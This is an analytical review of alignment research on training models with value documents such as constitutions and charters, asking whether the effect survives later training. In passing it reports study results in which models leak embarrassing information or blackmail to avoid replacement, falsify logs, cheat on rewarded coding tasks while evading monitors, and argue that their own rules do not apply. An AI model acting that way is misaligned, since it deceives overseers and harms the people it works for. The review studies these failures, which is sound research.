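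Other warnings, such as labelling the claims as fiction or giving them a 3% chance of being true, still left a smaller model believing them more than 97% of the time. Adding the correct facts, such as the name of the sprinter who really won, lowered belief only to 39.9%. Putting the negation inside the claim itself, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", worked for the two claims tested, reducing belief to 0% for one and 7% for the other.

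"The assistant does not seek approval" has its negation inside the claim, so on this evidence a model should mostly learn it correctly. The earlier documents saying that Claude never engages in reward hacking had the same form, and they reduced cheating. Cautionary tales are riskier. If a model is trained on a memo in which an assistant flatters an investor for two pages, under a heading that says a good assistant would never behave like this, it may learn the flattery but not the warning in the heading. In a similar test, Mayne and colleagues trained models on conversations in which an assistant misbehaved, each with a warning against replying that way. One model became misaligned about as often as it did without the warnings, but this wasn't true of every model.

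Even a well-placed "not" can leave a model associating a subject with what the sentence denies. The 7% came from documents that said an invented character, Brennan Holloway, was not a dentist. When asked openly about his job, the model denied that he was a dentist, but it sometimes wrote "dentist" in fill-the-gap questions. Belief fell to 1.6% when the researchers stopped the model from learning to predict words about dentistry. Thousands of sentences denying that the assistant seeks approval might similarly lead a model to associate the assistant with approval. A developer could avoid this by describing what the assistant does, as in "The assistant told the reviewer that the figure he had passed was wrong."

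### Predicting what training on a value will change

If a value's description told developers what a model would learn, two values with similar descriptions should have similar effects. Liu and colleagues tested this with 66 values from Anthropic's constitution. They trained four base models on one value at a time, using demonstrations for all 66 values and, separately, pairs of better and worse replies for 49 of them. They then measured how training on one value changed a model's adherence to the others, in about 11,000 scenarios where two values conflict. If adherence to a second value goes from a to a′, the effect is

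G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if adherence rises, and G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

A score of 0.5 means training on the first value closed half of the remaining gap on the second, and −1 means the model no longer follows the second value at all.

The researchers then looked for something that would have predicted these effects before training. The similarity of the values' written descriptions, as measured by a separate language model, had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the effects. The researchers also recorded each base model's activations on replies that supported or opposed a value. The similarity of the resulting patterns had a correlation of 0.45 with the effects, out of a possible 0.89 for this kind of measure. The separate language model also predicted the effects much better when it compared examples of conduct instead of descriptions.

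Two values can therefore have similar descriptions but quite different effects on a model, so a developer may not be able to anticipate the effects of "honesty" by reading its definition. But a separate and much simpler model processed the descriptions, so the figure of 0.05 does not show that the trained networks misunderstood them. The networks also never trained on the descriptions. Descriptions might predict more when a model trains on documents, where they make up much of the text.

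The study also found that the pattern of similarities between values was much the same in every base model, with an average correlation of 0.84 between models. This is encouraging for naming, because we would expect a shared pattern if pretraining gives networks fairly stable concepts of values, which is part of what the distinctness premise assumes.

The same measurements may help developers decide which values to teach together. Liu and colleagues trained one small model on 64 sets of six values, then tested it by inserting a reply that violated those values into a conversation. The model recovered more often when the activation patterns for its six values were similar (a correlation of 0.43), but similar descriptions of the values gave no reliable advantage.

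### The tone of a constitution without its values

Text about good values also has a recognisably patient, earnest and careful tone. If documents work mainly by teaching that tone, documents with the same tone and no values should work about as well. In *Constitutional Adapters*, Lowet and Kurzeja (2026) had a model write a fictional handbook on careful work that mirrors the structure and tone of Claude's constitution but contains nothing about ethics, honesty, harm or AI. One section is about "mistakes and spoiled work".

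They generated two matched sets of about 18,000 texts each from the constitution and the handbook. Both sets contain stories about AI characters and conversations in which an assistant gives advice. They used each set to train small add-ons for Qwen3.5-4B, leaving the model itself unchanged. One type supplies extra weights, and the other adds learned patterns to the model's activations. The figures below are averages over three training runs.

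| Add-on | Leaks embarrassing information | Calls tools correctly | Gives in to users (1 to 10, lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 78% | 7.0 |
| Extra weights, handbook | 41% | 69% | 5.2 |
| Extra weights, constitution | 2% | 61% | 3.8 |
| Steering, handbook | 15% | 45% | 6.6 |
| Steering, constitution | 2% | 50% | 3.9 |

In the leaking test, the model works as a company's email agent and can reveal embarrassing information to reach its goal or avoid being replaced. With extra weights, the handbook's tone did nothing to prevent leaking, while the constitution nearly eliminated it. This is strong evidence against the idea that only tone matters.

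The steering results look less clear. The handbook reduced leaking from 39% to 15%, but it also badly damaged the model's ability to use tools, so the model may have leaked less because it could no longer operate its email. Google DeepMind's researchers had run into the same problem in their tests, where a model that could no longer call tools could appear to be refusing on principle.

The test most relevant to honesty measures whether the model gives in to users against its better judgement. On this test, the handbook's extra weights produced an improvement more than half as large as the constitution's. Careful work may include sticking to a right answer, so some of what looks like honesty could be diligence. However, the test had only ten scenarios, and the handbook helped very little when used for steering.

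Lowet and Kurzeja also subtracted the handbook add-on from the constitution add-on to remove what they had in common. Against attackers who try to extract harmful help over many turns, the constitution add-ons raised the rate of successful defence by about 15 percentage points before the subtraction and about 30 after it. If the shared tone had produced the gain, removing it should have made the gain smaller.

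This comparison separates tone from content, but not a value from its topic. The constitution texts are full of dilemmas and oversight, while the handbook texts cover subjects like gardening and home repair. Separating value from topic would again require documents that endorse the opposite values. Both sets also show assistants at work, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of bare statements of a value.

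### Varied cases and explained trade-offs

A defender of training on documents can answer that most of these failures come from poor documents, and that developers know how to write better ones. Varied cases separate a value from the features that usually accompany it. If the honest assistant praises good stories as well as criticising bad ones, the network can't predict its replies by expecting bad news. Documents can also explain trade-offs, such as why an honest assistant can still keep a patient's secret, so the network learns when a trait should be less prominent. Both remedies also work against the wording reading, because the network has to predict what the assistant does as well as how it talks.

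A fair amount of evidence supports this. Kutasov and colleagues found consistent gains from improving the quality and diversity of their data, and combining principles with demonstrations worked best. Even adding definitions of tools that the assistant never used helped. Perhaps the models had linked good conduct to the look of a plain conversation, and the tool definitions weakened that link. In experiments by Li and colleagues, explaining the values behind a set of rules made models much less likely to twist the rules into excuses.

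Google DeepMind's researchers replaced their short list of traits with a fuller one that explained trade-offs. Before generating each document, they specified which trait it should show, what Gemini would do because of it, and how a reader would learn the reason. They also mixed their demonstrations with ordinary training conversations, which supplied many requests where the traits were irrelevant. This greatly reduced the damage to the model's other abilities. The researchers changed many things between their failures and their successes, so they can't say which changes mattered.

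Baines and colleagues compared cases with descriptions in a more controlled test. Their models assign ships to trade routes under a charter of seven rules. The training documents covered all seven rules, but the later demonstrations covered only five. For the other two, training on the documents raised compliance from 19% to 53% in one model and from 26% to 37% in another. When the researchers replaced the documents that showed anyone applying those two rules with the same amount of description, the gains shrank in both models. The cases had therefore supplied part of the benefit, and description could not fully replace them.

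Good documents may not be enough even so, as OpenAI's negative results on realistic tests suggest.

Developers also have to notice a companion feature before they can vary it. Google DeepMind's researchers partly automated this after the "1+1" failure. One language model reads batches of training examples and lists recurring patterns, and another counts how often each pattern appears in the whole set. This scan would probably pick up that the honest assistant always brings bad news. It is less likely to flag a pattern that the scanning model treats as part of honesty, since that model learned the word from much the same text.

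## Whether the selected concept survives later training

Documents that name a value come early in training, however good they are. The developer then trains the model on conversations, code and graded tasks, which again show behaviour rather than name the value behind it. This data may fit the concept that the documents selected, but it usually fits several rival concepts too, and if some of it is wrong, a rival may fit it better. Documents about an honest assistant have a lasting benefit only if their effect survives this later training.

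Bayes' rule suggests that a lead created by the documents should survive later training on cases where the two readings agree, because those cases leave the odds unchanged. Cases where the readings disagree can undo it quickly. If a rewarded reply has a probability of 0.95 on the approval reading and 0.05 on the value reading, five such replies outweigh starting odds of a million to one in favour of honesty. A real network might change more slowly. Baines and colleagues built a task in which they could vary the number of contrary cases and observe the effect.

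### A charter, a price list and 164 contrary examples

In the task, called Dispatch, a model works as a clerk in an invented seafaring region and assigns trading crews to voyages. A charter of seven rules determines the right crew. Three rules determine which crews qualify. One of these, for example, requires a crew's skill to be at least equal to the difficulty of the voyage. The other four rank the crews that qualify, starting with whichever has had the fewest voyages that year. The charter never mentions price. The rival motive is profit, which means hiring the crew with the lowest total quote.

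The researchers trained one copy of a model on documents about clerks who follow the charter and another on documents about clerks who maximise profit. A control copy was trained only on ordinary text. All three then went through general instruction training and 8,192 demonstrations in which the crew the charter called for was also the cheapest. In each demonstration, the assistant named the crew in a single line without giving a reason. In the tests, a clerk following the charter would choose a different crew from one maximising profit, and the charter's crew cost about one and a half times as much as the cheapest on average.

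The table gives the results for the largest model, GLM-4.5-Air. Each cell shows how often it chose the charter's crew, then how often it chose the cheapest crew. The rest of the time, it chose a third crew or gave an unreadable answer.

| Subject of the documents | All demonstrations ambiguous | 2% favour the cheapest crew | 2% favour the charter's crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% / 7% | 13% / 82% | 92% / 5% |
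| Profit | 5% / 92% | 0% / 62% | 38% / 46% |
| Neither (control) | 37% / 55% | 5% / 92% | 77% / 9% |

When the demonstrations were ambiguous, the documents determined which motive the model learned, much as in the cheese experiment. The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 demonstrations, or 2%, with ones that favoured the other motive. After this change, the charter model followed the charter 13% of the time, down from 90%, and the profit model chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time, down from 92%.

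Baines and colleagues describe both changes as reversals, but the second was only partial. The profit model still chose the cheapest crew more often than the charter's choice, while a control that saw the same demonstrations chose the cheapest only 9% of the time, so the profit documents kept much of their influence. The charter documents kept little, since 13% is not far above the control's 5%. In two smaller Gemma models, both sets of documents lost nearly all their influence. Giving GLM-4.5-Air about five times as much training on charter documents raised the 13% only to 17%.

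The altered demonstrations are no longer ambiguous. "Hire the cheapest crew" fits all 8,192 of them, while "follow the charter" fits 98%, or all but 164. A careful statistician who had read the charter documents would probably switch to the first rule too, unless she had some reason to treat the 164 cases as mistakes. The model's switch is therefore weak evidence that documents have little effect.

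Honesty and approval can be related in the same way. Suppose graders reward a flattering falsehood one time in fifty and otherwise reward honest replies. Then "be honest" fits 98% of the rewards, and "say what graders approve of" fits them all. Most developers would consider 98% accuracy very good for graders. The comparison with Dispatch is imperfect, because its contrary cases followed a simple rule and looked just like the test cases. Grader errors scattered without a pattern would give a network much less to learn from.

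Most of the documents' effect disappeared after training on another mixture, in which 80% of the demonstrations were ambiguous, 10% favoured the charter and 10% favoured profit. This result is harder to justify as good statistical inference, because the opposing cases should roughly cancel and leave the documents to determine which rule the models follow. Perhaps the models learned to follow each rule some of the time, which predicts such data better than following either rule consistently.

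### The charter in conversation

The researchers interviewed two charter models. One, trained only on ambiguous demonstrations, followed the charter in 90% of cases; the other, trained on the set in which 2% of demonstrations favoured profit, followed it in 13%. The two were nearly identical in conversation, so an auditor who relied on interviews would have passed both. They did about equally well on a quiz about the charter, mentioned its criteria about as often when asked how they would pick a crew, and had similar views on whether a firm should honour its fairness policy or buy from a cheaper supplier.

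As the price of the charter's crew rose, the first model kept following the charter, while the second followed it less and less often.

The researchers also tested adding reminders to the prompt of a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters. Listing the charter's rules made a significant difference, but telling the model to follow the charter by name did not. The model had read the name in tens of thousands of documents and could presumably have explained it, but the name alone did not get it to apply the rules when making choices. For a smaller Gemma model, the researchers added phrases such as "sign-off complete under the Charter" to the assistant's replies in the demonstrations, which had no strong effect on how the model generalised.

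### Rules without demonstrations

The two charter rules that the later demonstrations left out represent situations that developers cannot demonstrate. The gains mentioned in the previous section were from 19% to 53% for GLM-4.5-Air and from 26% to 37% for the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Both models followed the five demonstrated rules almost perfectly, with or without documents.

When the researchers replaced the documents' worked examples of the two rules with general descriptions, the gains fell "by a factor of" 0.73 in GLM-4.5-Air and 0.35 in Gemma. This wording could mean that those fractions of the gains remained or that they were lost. If they remained, GLM's gain shrank from 34 percentage points to about 25, and Gemma's from 11 to about 4. If they were lost, the gains shrank to about 9 and 7 points.

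The figures are clearer in a separate experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. The researchers removed the worked examples of every rule from the charter documents, leaving only descriptions, then trained on ambiguous demonstrations. Charter-following rose from 22% to 37%, about a third of the gain from the full documents, which had raised it to 65%.

By contrast, removing the worked examples from the profit documents made almost no difference. That model chose the cheapest crew in 81% of cases after documents with worked examples and in 79% after documents without them, against 69% for the control. There was less room for improvement, so the comparison is weak. But the naming argument is about concepts the network already has, and it already has the concept "cheapest", whereas it has to learn the charter from scratch.

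Later training can also weaken a described rule without contradicting it. Baines and colleagues invented a programming language called Python 4, whose rules include ending every line with two semicolons and writing 12000 as 12_000. They described eight such rules in documents, then gave demonstrations that used four of them and neither used nor broke the other four. After about a thousand demonstrations, GLM-4.5-Air used the demonstrated rules more often (91% of the time, up from 76%) and the others less often (50%, down from 75%).

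### Replacing demonstrations with reward

The researchers also tried reinforcement learning on the ambiguous Dispatch task. This needed a model that could reason, so they trained a base version of Gemma 4 on the documents and added the resulting change in its weights to the released chat version. The reward did not distinguish between the two motives, since the charter's crew was always the cheapest.

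Baines and colleagues report that, after supervised demonstrations, the charter documents still made a 34% difference over the control in this model. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, the difference was 8%, and both the charter model and the control mostly chose the cheapest crew.

The idealised mixture of policies may explain this. When two policies earn the same reward, the one with the larger starting share extends its lead. The documents had raised the share of charter-following, but before this training even the charter model still chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than it followed the charter (32% against 26%). A developer who adds documents about honesty may have the same problem if the assistant starts out mainly seeking approval.

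When the model could reason in writing, the documents gave it a moderate advantage, which shrank slightly over 256 steps of training. In its reasoning, the model often used ideas from the charter to narrow the choice, sometimes quoting it word for word, and then chose the cheapest crew. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had forgotten some of the rules or was ignoring them.

### The cheese experiment on six models

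Baines and colleagues also repeated the cheese experiment that Li and colleagues had run on one model, this time on six. They asked a more demanding question. Documents praising American things might make a model more pro-American by themselves, whatever it later reads about cheese. For the documents to settle what the model learns from the cheese transcripts, they should have a larger effect in combination with those transcripts. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, the extra effect is

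[T(documents, cheese) − T(no documents, cheese)] − [T(documents, no cheese) − T(no documents, no cheese)].

Of the twelve such figures (six models, two values), six were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. There is no obvious pattern. The Llama model had the largest effect for America (0.16) and none for affordability, while Mistral-Nemo had the largest for affordability (0.20) and none for America. In Llama and OLMo, training on the affordability documents and then the cheese transcripts did no better than training on the transcripts alone.

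That last result conflicts with the original experiment, which also used a Llama model. The repetition was approximate because some of the original data and scoring code were unavailable, and it used one training run per condition, while the original averaged four. Even where the extra effect was zero, the documents may have shifted the model's preferences directly, which would still be useful to a developer. The stronger claim that documents control how a model interprets ambiguous examples looks less secure.

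The documents did better in a test with more realistic values. Li and colleagues had used documents and demonstrations to discourage a company's email agent from doing harm to avoid being replaced. Baines and colleagues reversed some of the demonstrations, so that the assistant's replies opposed the principles in the documents. In Qwen2.5-32B, reversing 2% of them raised the rate of harmful actions from 6% to 31% with the documents, and from 44% to 65% without them. The documents therefore lowered the rate by about as much as before, 34 percentage points compared with 38. When 20% of the demonstrations were reversed, the rate with the documents reached 67%, as high as it would have been without either kind of training.

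Li and colleagues had reported a much flatter curve in an experiment of this kind. But their curve started at about 50% with no reversed examples, which left the rate little room to rise. Elsewhere in their paper, they reported 5% for the same conditions.

### Invented names and familiar words

Dispatch tests only part of the naming argument. No network has a concept of this charter before it is trained on the documents, so the distinctness premise fails, and training has to create the concept as well as select it. The competing concept is very simple and already familiar. Honesty, by contrast, is at least as familiar as approval. A concept that the network has used throughout pretraining might survive contrary examples better than one it learned recently, though nobody has shown this.

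*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence. The researchers added a meaningless new token to a model's vocabulary and wrote documents to give it a meaning. In the documents, AIs behave badly for research purposes when the token marks their situation as a quarantine, and behave normally otherwise. The researchers then trained the model on dangerous medical, financial and sporting advice, with the token in every prompt, and tested it without the token.

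A model with 120 billion parameters learned a meaning for a previously meaningless name from documents, and that meaning changed what the model learned afterwards. It gave risky advice in 21% of cases, compared with 49% for a model that had seen the same prompts but no documents. On broader tests of misconduct, the rates were 17% and 41%.

The same method did not work reliably in models with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts similar to the training prompts could also bring back the bad behaviour without the token. Inoculation prompting, which used no documents, did better on risky advice and about as well on the broader tests. It only added an ordinary English instruction to give harmful advice during the later training. This gives some support to naming, since familiar words worked at least as well as 300 million tokens of text about an unfamiliar one. However, the instruction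 also described the bad behaviour more exactly than the token did.

### Good and bad examples with similar effects

OpenAI's experiment with stories of good and bad AIs tested whether the effect of the documents survives a more typical later stage of training. The reasoning training that followed rewarded correct answers in mathematics, code and similar subjects. The researchers left out safety training so that it would not obscure the documents' effect.

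The model trained on good choices and the one trained on bad choices differed on multiple-choice questions like those in the documents. The gap was smaller on questions from an AI safety textbook, which were slightly less like the documents, and there was almost no gap on most conversational tests. One exception was a test of blackmail, where the model trained on good choices was less inclined to blackmail.

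The results were no clearer when the models acted as agents. The model trained on good choices did best on some of these tests, such as not falsifying logs, but worst on another that involved checking long documents. Averaged over all the agentic tests, neither model differed significantly from one that had no such documents in its training.

OpenAI also suggests that a model for which alignment failures are more salient may learn good behaviour faster from reinforcement learning. That would explain why both models matched or beat the third on every conversational test, but not why the extra salience made no overall difference on the agentic tests. The researchers also say the documents may have taught the models to recognise when they were being tested. They think 340 million tokens may have been too few, or that documents of another kind would work better.

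The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining*, which had found that their effects on smaller models lasted through later training, though in weakened form. An early draft of the paper also reports that after further harmless fine-tuning, models with 6.9 billion parameters drifted back towards the rates of misconduct they had before post-training. Those models seem to have retained what they learned from the documents better than what they learned in post-training.

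### Rewarding the opposite

Khursheed and colleagues taught GPT-OSS-20B its constitution with documents, then demonstrations, then reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether it followed the rules. This was much more thorough than training on documents alone. As a deliberately hard test, they then rewarded the model for breaking one of the rules.

In one version, the model earned reward for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. Without a constitution, GPT-OSS-20B went from answering 8% of these requests harmfully to answering 82% harmfully in 60 steps. The models with constitutions had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they were about as harmful as the model without one. When the researchers kept rewarding obedience to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. A constitution with no rule against harm slowed the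 change about as much as the others did, so that rule did not cause the delay.

The rule did affect how the models reasoned. In 92% of the harmful answers from models with constitutions, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for GPT-OSS-20B after training with the same reward. One model's reasoning treated a request about using stolen credit cards as acceptable because it involved only "non-lethal crime". These models still had a rule against serious harm, but they classed fewer and fewer things as serious harm.

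If the reasoning reflects what drives the behaviour, the model learned the intended concept from the documents, and later training changed what it takes the words to mean. Herd had warned that a representation's practical meaning can change while any part of the network keeps learning. A rule offers no protection if the model avoids breaking it by redefining its words. The reasoning might instead be an excuse for an answer the model would have given anyway, and the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, putting the constitution back in the prompt did not restore the refusals.

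In the other version, the researchers trained models on coding tasks that rewarded cheating. GPT-OSS-20B's rate of cheating on one set of new tasks rose from 3% to 38%, and the models with constitutions also learned to cheat. Automated monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating on the tasks adapted from real software repairs.

The constitution still had some influence on tasks that weren't rewarded. On written tasks unlike the coding ones, such as composing a thank-you note for a grader that counts grateful phrases, the models with constitutions cheated about half as often as GPT-OSS-20B. After the training on harmful requests, GPT-OSS-20B also lied more about facts, while the models with constitutions lied barely more than before. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing that trained honesty survives later training, although the constitution hadn't made the models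 much more honest by this measure in the first place.

The preference for certain cheeses mostly survived later training, but the preference for American things often faded, even when the training did not reward breaking rules. In one of the three constitutions, the preference for American things was supposed to be the reason for the cheese rule. The model with that constitution kept its cheese preference at least as reliably as the others, which suggests that the reason did little to maintain it.

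### Why Anthropic's gains lasted

Kutasov and colleagues found that models trained at Anthropic on documents about Claude's constitution kept their lead through reinforcement learning. This result does not necessarily contradict the other studies, because the studies differ in many ways.

| Study | Whom the documents describe | Later training | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kutasov and colleagues | Claude, and AIs in fiction | Reward for harmless behaviour | The lead over models without documents |
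| OpenAI | Invented AIs | Reward for correct answers in mathematics, code and similar tasks | A difference on questions close to the documents |
| Baines and colleagues, Dispatch | Invented clerks | Demonstrations, 2% of them contrary | Little in most models |
| Khursheed and colleagues | ChatGPT | Reward for breaking a rule | Some good conduct outside the rewarded tasks |

Khursheed and colleagues think the direction of the later reward may be responsible. Anthropic's reward encouraged the behaviour that the documents described, while theirs punished it. This fits the Bayesian account and the Dispatch results, where the researchers varied only the contrary share. But it does not explain every result, since OpenAI's reward was unrelated to the documents and the Python 4 demonstrations never broke the rules that faded. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, which studies a real value, a model's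 score dropped from 77% to 52% after training on 5,000 unrelated examples, so neutral training can evidently weaken a lesson too. Nobody has yet compared copies of one document-trained model after reward that encourages the described behaviour, reward that punishes it and reward unrelated to it.

The subject of the documents may also matter. Anthropic's documents were largely about the model being trained, while OpenAI's were about AIs that the model had no particular reason to identify with. This is plausible because describing compassion as natural to AI assistants helped in the work on animals, but no study has varied the subject and then applied heavy reinforcement learning. No study has tested the contrast between familiar values and invented rules this way either. OpenAI's effect shrank as the tests became less like the documents, so the difference between them explains part of its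 result. It can't explain all of it, because Anthropic's blackmail test was also very unlike its documents.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's findings may conflict less than the headlines suggest. Anthropic compared models trained on good documents with models trained on none. If OpenAI had made only that comparison, its conversational tests would have looked like a modest success, because the model trained on good choices did as well as the third model or better on all of them. The result was disappointing because the model trained on bad choices did about as well. Anthropic has not reported a comparison with models trained on bad documents, so its lasting gains could come partly from the subject of the documents.
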